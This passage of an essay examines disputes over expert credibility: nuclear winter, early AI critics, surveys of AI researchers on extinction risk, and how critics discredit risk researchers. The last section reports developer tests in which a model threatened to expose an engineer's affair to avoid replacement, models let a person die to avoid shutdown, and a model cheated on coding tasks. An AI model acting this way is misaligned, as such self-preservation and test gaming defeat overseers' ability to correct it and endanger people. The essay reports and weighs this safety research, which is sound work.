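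The TTAPS team were right that smoke from a nuclear war could be disastrous for countries that took no part in it, and no one has refuted this in over 40 years. But they were too confident about how severe the effects would be, and later researchers discounted their suggestion of a sharp threshold, perhaps as low as 100 megatons, above which a nuclear winter would follow. Seitz was right that they had leaned towards worst cases, but he was wrong to claim that the idea had collapsed.

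### Money and policy after nuclear winter

The attacks did not stop the funding at first. The US government spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in fiscal 1985 and planned $5.5 million for 1986, according to GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, a report by Congress's auditors. Congress held hearings and made the Pentagon write an assessment. The Pentagon concluded that the danger strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence, as it was already doing. President Reagan called nuclear winter ["theoretically possible"](#), as the National Security Archive (2022) records, and used it to argue for missile defence.

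Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter changed any country's nuclear policy.

By 1994, scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War. They also blame the mixing of science with politics, which gave officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the conclusions. Much of the later research funding came from outside the US government, including from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

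### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The early critics of AI had the opposite complaint, that experts were promising too much. When Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s, his students told him that the theories of knowledge he taught were obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory at the university was about to build a machine that could think (Brey, 2001). Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, then hired Dreyfus to assess the field. Armer had expected an impartial critic and delayed publishing his paper, according to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. RAND released the paper, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in December 1965, and it sold very well.

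Dreyfus argued that work on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had followed the same course, with quick early success and then stagnation. He thought this was because programs follow explicit rules and search through possibilities one by one, whereas people notice what matters without listing everything that does not, and use context to understand ambiguous sentences. He concluded that adding rules would not close the gap, any more than better furnaces would have helped alchemists make gold. The paper's title was an insult, but Dreyfus based his argument on evidence. He reported that no program yet played even good amateur chess, although Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

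Researchers at MIT responded to Dreyfus with both rebuttal and mockery. In 1967 he lost to a chess program written there, and a newsletter for AI researchers gleefully reported the defeat. In 1968 Seymour Papert, a mathematician in Minsky's laboratory, circulated a long memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. In the abstract, Papert makes fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about that, and an engineer at Bell Labs built a ping-pong robot in the 1980s. Many of Dreyfus's colleagues also shunned him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, recalled being the only member of the AI community who would be seen eating lunch with him.

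Dreyfus was right about the timetable. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. He was also right that writing down rules would not give programs common sense, and the programs of the 1970s and 1980s failed for lack of it. But his doubts in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) went too far. Programs that learn from examples now translate, converse and interpret ambiguous sentences on ordinary digital computers, without the human body and upbringing he thought such understanding required.

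Some people now cite Dreyfus as a prophet whom the profession punished. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* likens this rediscovery to a conspiracy theory, in which "the truth was there all along". Dreyfus was treated shabbily at MIT, but that isn't evidence for his views. His criticism also did the field no visible harm, since the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, kept funding Minsky's laboratory generously.

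### The perceptron

The same laboratory was also in dispute with researchers who wanted to build AI by a different method. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which paid for the work, promoted the machine extravagantly. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the Navy expected it to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

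In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons have strict limits. The simplest example is a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold makes it answer "yes" whenever exactly one input is 1 and "no" otherwise.

- When both inputs are 0 the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
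- When one input is 1 the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
- It follows that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and so greater than t. The perceptron therefore also answers "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

No choice of weights avoids this. A network with a middle layer can solve the problem easily, using one unit to detect "at least one" and another to detect "both". Minsky and Papert knew that, but nobody had a good way to train a middle layer. They wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and that testing this judgment was an important research problem.

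Many people remembered the guess as though it were part of the proof. In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran calls this the official history of the controversy. It held that Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could go no further, so researchers had to abandon them. He argues that this reading came from the rise of symbolic AI, the approach based on explicit rules, which by then had its own leaders and control over resources. Researchers at the time also read the proofs in other ways. The official history changed again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

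Money was part of the quarrel from the start. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that the Navy gave Rosenblatt much less than ARPA gave symbolic AI, citing a Navy research official quoted by Olazaran. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, available on Daily Papert, Papert joked that the usual story cast him in a fairy tale about two rival sisters. He admitted some hostility behind the book he wrote with Minsky, and said they had both thought people were wasting funds and effort on perceptrons, but he denied that this was their main reason for writing it.

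The proofs in the book are correct and were a fair answer to the Navy's publicity, but the guess was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains the middle layers by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error. Today's language models are based on many-layered networks trained this way. Rosenblatt had died in 1971, when his approach was out of favour and had little funding.

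### Lighthill and the British cuts

In Britain the sceptic, the distinguished applied mathematician James Lighthill, had official backing. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked him to review AI. One reason, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill 1973 Report*, was that researchers at Edinburgh were pressing the council to buy an expensive American computer. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on this "apparently independent" report. Lighthill may have needed little steering, because Agar also found that he had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

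Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain and mind, but according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he was far more dismissive of AI pursued for its own sake. His main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem (the "combinatorial explosion") that methods which work on toy examples fail on real ones. This was a sound criticism of the programs of 1973. He also passed on the suggestion that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, which was about the researchers' motives rather than their programs.

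John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, answered for the field in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited no specific papers. This was a remark about Lighthill himself, but it was relevant because the council was relying on his judgement. McCarthy's main objection was that Lighthill had left out the purpose of the research, which was to study how intelligence works in general, whether in a brain or a machine. He conceded that progress had been only moderate.

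British funding for AI shrank after 1973, and work continued at only a few universities. The government returned to the field on a large scale in 1983, when it started a computing programme mainly out of fear of Japanese competition. Lighthill was right that the methods of his day would not scale up. But he saw little future for general-purpose AI, and a council that took his advice could not learn that better methods were possible.

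### Standing and truth

Sagan lost standing when his warning about the Kuwait oil fires proved wrong, but whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter is still an open question. Neural networks, which Rosenblatt championed, now dominate the field that stopped supporting him. Minsky and Papert guessed wrong about neural networks but kept their reputations for decades. Lighthill damaged AI research, whose central ambition he had underestimated. Dreyfus was an outcast at MIT even though he was right about the limits of rule-based AI. Some admirers now treat him as vindicated, although computers have done much that he thought impossible.

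These cases are famous partly because the judgments were later reversed, so they cannot show how often discredited people turn out to be right. Combe, the Edinburgh phrenologist, for example, was wrong and stayed discredited.

The chess game and the oil fires were public humiliations that anyone could follow, but each tested only something close to the real question. A program that beats a philosopher at chess may still lack common sense, and smoke from an oil well may not behave like smoke from a burning city. The real questions were duller and already in print. For nuclear winter, the question was how much soot reaches the stratosphere. For neural networks, it was whether anyone could train a middle layer, and Minsky and Papert had themselves said that somebody should find out.

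## Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

William Hamilton tried to discredit phrenology by asking for one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. In the dispute over AI risk, both sides instead cite surveys of AI researchers. AI risk researchers cite surveys in which the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparable. Their critics cite one in which only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures are correct, and they are compatible, because the same person could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

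### The poll of AAAI fellows

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much smarter than people could be disastrous, and that work on the problem should begin long before anyone can build one. He also reported surveys of AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the resulting press coverage was overdone and ran his own poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent it to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for contributions usually sustained over at least a decade.

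Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when "we" would achieve it, which was the survey's only question (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*). Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

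One of the 54 was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was worried about this threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had asked experts for a date and then reported their answers as an opinion about danger. They added that his numbers would equally support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom thought that the researchers he surveyed had given too little weight to late dates. He had also asked about outcomes, in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

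They were right about the poll, because people can think a danger is serious even if they don't expect it for 30 years, as many do with climate change. But their own figure slightly overstates the concern, because an outcome can be bad on balance and still fall far short of extinction.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting, in his article, an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He said that he and his critics agreed that people should avoid personal attacks and judge AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the objection that his poll had never asked about a threat, nor did he withdraw the conclusion he had drawn from the poll.

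### Asking about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, does ask about the threat. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778.

Nearly all respondents to the 2023 survey answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".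 The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of this question.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

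The medians were the same in 2022 for the three questions asked in both years, although the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

Critics of the risk researchers can quote several other answers from the survey. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Respondents also rated eleven worrying scenarios, and the largest share, 86%, thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. And 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many respondents evidently thought that the public worried about the wrong things but that some risks from AI still deserved concern.

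Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

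Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for the first row of the table, but the other three questions didn't contain that assumption, and their answers were at least as high. Van Erven's complaint applies to all four, since respondents may have had quite different disasters in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, so a headline about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity overstates what respondents said.

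Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts takes money from funders linked to effective altruism. That is a good reason to check the survey's wording and sample, which anyone can do because the team published its questions and anonymised data.

### Who was asked and who replied

Choosing a survey's sampling frame, the list from which it draws people, means deciding who is an expert. Etzioni drew from eminent researchers, many late in their careers. Grace drew from recent authors at two machine-learning conferences in 2022, and at five conferences and a journal in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that Grace had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace could not invite AI ethics researchers who published only there. Grace's team found that adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the answers, but all four were technical.

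Surveys of other groups have produced different results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part.

Low response rates are a problem for nearly all these surveys. AI Impacts got replies from 17% of the people it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among everyone contacted, the true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of those who didn't reply would have given that high a chance, to about 94%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone can't rule them out, so the case for the survey depends on evidence about who didn't reply.

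AI Impacts has quite a lot of evidence on response bias in its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people $50 to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Women were about a third less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. The most useful check is that people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so the result did not come from people already preoccupied with the risk.

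People who refuse on principle to take part, as Dietterich did, are harder to count. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and 2 of them said they had declined partly to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

### What the wording does

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better than people by 2047. For every *occupation* the date was 2116, even though occupations seem to be made up of tasks. Respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when asked to name the year, and 34 years away when given years and asked for probabilities.

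Similarly, in the table above, the median probability for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for a catastrophe caused by AI, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more probable. The difference is smaller than it looks, because people answer in round numbers and the shares giving at least 10% were close, at 51% and 47%. Still, a real measurement of risk would not give the narrower category the higher probability.

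Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Those given examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write "5%" mean something so tiny, since they could have written 0% or 1%. She also notes that the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both replies are reasonable, but her team accepts that a similar effect might apply to its respondents.

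The percentages are therefore poor estimates of risk and better evidence of researchers' attitudes. Grace made roughly this point in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, saying that the exact figure matters less than the fact that most AI researchers do not find such a disaster strongly implausible. Claims that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously are false.

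### The three per cent

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) wanted to avoid probabilities altogether. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online archive and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%.

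The team presented this as a "corrective" to the AI safety camp. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, contrasts the result with the warnings of "doomers" and answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) covered the survey and quoted the team's complaint that a few powerful people, some of them "self-proclaimed 'experts'", were drowning out other researchers.

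The survey does not support that use, because someone may worry most about a likely harm and still think an unlikely disaster is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. By the same measure, only 4.5% of AI researchers care most about bias and 4.0% about privacy, and the UCL team would hardly conclude that the profession is unconcerned about discrimination.

The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. One answer filed under disempowerment feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which is close to the catastrophe that AI Impacts asked about. Combined, the three categories would give at most 8.4%, since one answer could belong to several. That is still a small minority, but it would be near the top of the list. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell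 the full story" and that a larger group worried about control.

Each team has also criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started their survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%. Only 5,318 people finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260, about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts' 15% also counts everyone who entered an answer, but 14% of those invited reached its last question, so its response rate was much higher on either count.

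The UCL team's objection to forecasting is serious, but it also weakens their own conclusion. If AI researchers have no special insight into future catastrophes, neither their worry nor their lack of it is good evidence of how large the risk is.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results in 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. As he argues, this is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger, since most of the respondents were academics. But it doesn't clearly show that alarm was growing, because 51% had already given at least a 10% chance on one version of the question in 2023. Alexander guesses that the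 numbers would be higher today. He may be right, but the survey was two years old when he wrote.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions differ too much for the two surveys to show a trend.

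Other surveyors have looked beyond people who build AI. In a Delphi study described by MIT Sloan, 272 international experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels that safety standards normally tolerate. Panellists in Delphi studies usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of a group of American national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* gives the group's size as 111. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported that project, so how the organisers chose the 111 matters at least as much as it did for AI Impacts.

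### Is machine learning the relevant skill?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about 10% of those he contacted. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always switch them off. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

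The least worried respondents also knew the least about the literature on AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should prioritise teaching such ideas better. But people's views could instead affect how much they read, because those who already fear AI have more reason to read about it and those who find the arguments weak may stop. Field surveyed only about ten safety researchers, and most had come through the same Cambridge fellowship programme, with which he was affiliated. They knew somewhat less than the other respondents about technical machine learning, so each group could accuse the other of not knowing the subject.

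The two groups' views partly overlapped. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Machine-learning researchers have expertise relevant to AI risk. They can judge whether a claimed ability is real, how training shapes a system's behaviour, and whether a proposed safeguard is likely to work. But skill at training neural networks doesn't give them special knowledge of the other things that affect whether a failure would become a catastrophe, such as how companies behave under competition, how quickly governments react, and what a hostile system could do with money, computers or laboratories.

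Expertise in AI doesn't make people good forecasters, even about AI. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but AI systems were already producing such theorems by 2026. People with a record of accurate forecasting aren't obviously reliable on AI risk either. In 2022, Karger's group of "superforecasters" gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and no one has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

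AI Impacts' best defense against the charge of bias is that researchers who have barely thought about AI risk give the same 5% estimate as everyone else. But if they do, their estimate probably isn't based on much expert study of the subject. It may only mean that they can't rule the risk out.

Dietterich proposed instead to fund careful analysis of each risk, so that people could examine the reasoning rather than count opinions. Grace answers that policymakers already act on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also thinks the uncertainty of such guesses is a reason for more dedicated analysis, so the two proposals are compatible.

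Even the three most celebrated researchers in the field disagree about AI risk, which shows the limits of technical knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers and, as Alexander reports, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year, when both men signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun thinks the probability of extinction is effectively zero, according to Field.

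Alexander says that LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That gives him a financial reason to play down the risk, but other heads of AI companies have the same reason and still issue warnings. Ignorance of neural networks cannot explain the split either, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all helped invent the modern kind. They disagree about what future systems will be like and whether people will be able to control them, and having two of the three prizewinners on one side does not settle those questions. Anyone who quotes Hinton or LeCun as "the expert" should also give his reasons, because the other man has the same credentials.

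## How do critics discredit AI risk researchers?

Critics who cannot fault Hinton's or Bengio's credentials say that AI risk researchers are speculating rather than doing science, that they have formed something like a religion, or that they serve an ideology descended from eugenics. Each accusation mixes a fair criticism of the research with an attack on the people who do it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

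Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and pollution there might then kill many of them, but he thought it "just not productive to work on that right now".

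Ng thought the danger was remote for a technical reason. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, and they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He also spoke as one of "those of us shipping AI technology", and the interviewer contrasted him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who did not know current systems well. In Gieryn's terms this is monopolization, because it treats building products as the qualification for having an opinion about where they lead. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016.

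Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had objected to Etzioni's poll, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. Nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell thought a better comparison than Ng's was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

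Russell was right about timing, but Ng had also said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away. That was a reasonable objection in 2015. It is much weaker now that programs trained on text translate fluently and researchers can experiment on a capable AI to study how it misbehaves.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

These accusations reached a wide audience in the spring of 2023. In the pause letter, dated 22 March, the signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (reprinted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). They wrote that such decisions should not be left to unelected technology leaders, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

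The Future of Life Institute's letter cited 12 pieces of research, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The title refers to the idea that a model strings words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which was a fair objection to a proposed rule. She also said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege". Bender called some of the claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter also cited, pointed out that AI could worsen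 the risks of nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing a researcher for one sentence did not imply that the researcher endorsed the letter, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Other critics looked into the beliefs of the letter's supporters. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many of them subscribed to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority, and that critics traced longtermism to the eugenics movement.

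Some people signed the letter without sharing its organisers' ideology. For Communications of the ACM, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 37 experts who had signed. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk. All of them thought that companies were releasing advanced AI too fast. Like AI ethics researchers, they were concerned about misinformation, lost jobs, the power of large companies and the working conditions of people who label training data. The 37 volunteers can't be taken as representative of the tens of thousands of people who signed.

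On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organisers used prominent signatories to make such concerns respectable. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and writers of standard textbooks. These names were a good answer to anyone who thought that only cranks feared extinction, but the statement gave no argument or evidence for the risk.

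Marc Andreessen, the accelerationist investor, dismissed the idea of killer robots "like you see in the movies" in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm Andreessen Horowitz published on 6 June 2023. Andreessen (2023) asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are good questions, but he then called the risk researchers' position "a conspiracy theory about math and code" and said it was so extreme that he would "question their motives as well". Later in the essay, he wrote about "apocalypse cults" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

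### Probabilities without a method

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a much more careful case in a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments relying on the numbers.

Some critics argue that two of the three ways a forecaster can persuade a doubter don't work for human extinction caused by AI. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species are poor guides to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The other is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they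 can work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In Karger's 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The participants had months to persuade each other and were offered money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

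A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with the true probabilities in each set spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other gives the true probability unless it is below 1%, in which case he says 1%, even for a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance. They ask how many questions it would take to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence.

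- Write ε for the floor, here 0.01. The floor makes a difference only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below it.
- On those questions, under the logarithmic score (a standard way of grading forecasts), it costs the second forecaster an amount of order ε. Averaged over all questions, the cost is of order ε², or about one part in 10,000.
- Luck makes scores vary much more than that. Over N questions, the average score has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N), which has to be well below ε² before the difference shows.
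- N must therefore be of order 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million questions.

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is about a trillion. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions would be easier because much of the luck would cancel out, but under the logarithmic score it would still take roughly 100,000 questions, a longer record than any forecaster has.

This is a strong argument against treating a 5% or 10% estimate as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since an estimate with no reliable basis may be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers, so possible overestimates matter more. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else would put the burden of proof on the companies. Martin found a similar disagreement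 in the dispute about nuclear winter. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't keep entirely to their own standard, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented.

Narayanan and Kapoor devote most of their essay to the evidence, but parts of it are about the forecasters. They write that in the AI safety community "the echo chamber can be deafening", and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment. They may be right, but they support these claims mainly by reasoning about who is likely to join such a community.

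### What tests on AI models can settle

Critics who call the whole subject speculation had a stronger case in 2015 or 2023 than they do now, because developers have since published tests in which their own models behave badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic risk researchers, cite several in the online appendix to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to an invented firm's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. In another invented scenario, models from several companies chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks.

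Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the accelerationist founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject blackmail and cheating by AI systems as evidence for this view. They argue that such behaviour is rare and is human rather than alien, and that millions of people use these systems every day and almost never catch one plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its real goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

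The critics have found a real weakness, because if bad behaviour confirms a theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, no test of today's models can refute it. But explaining the behaviour by "human drives" is hardly easier to refute, since people have behaved in almost every way a model might. That explanation is also not very reassuring, because a machine far more capable than people that resorted to blackmail when threatened would be dangerous even if its motives were familiar.

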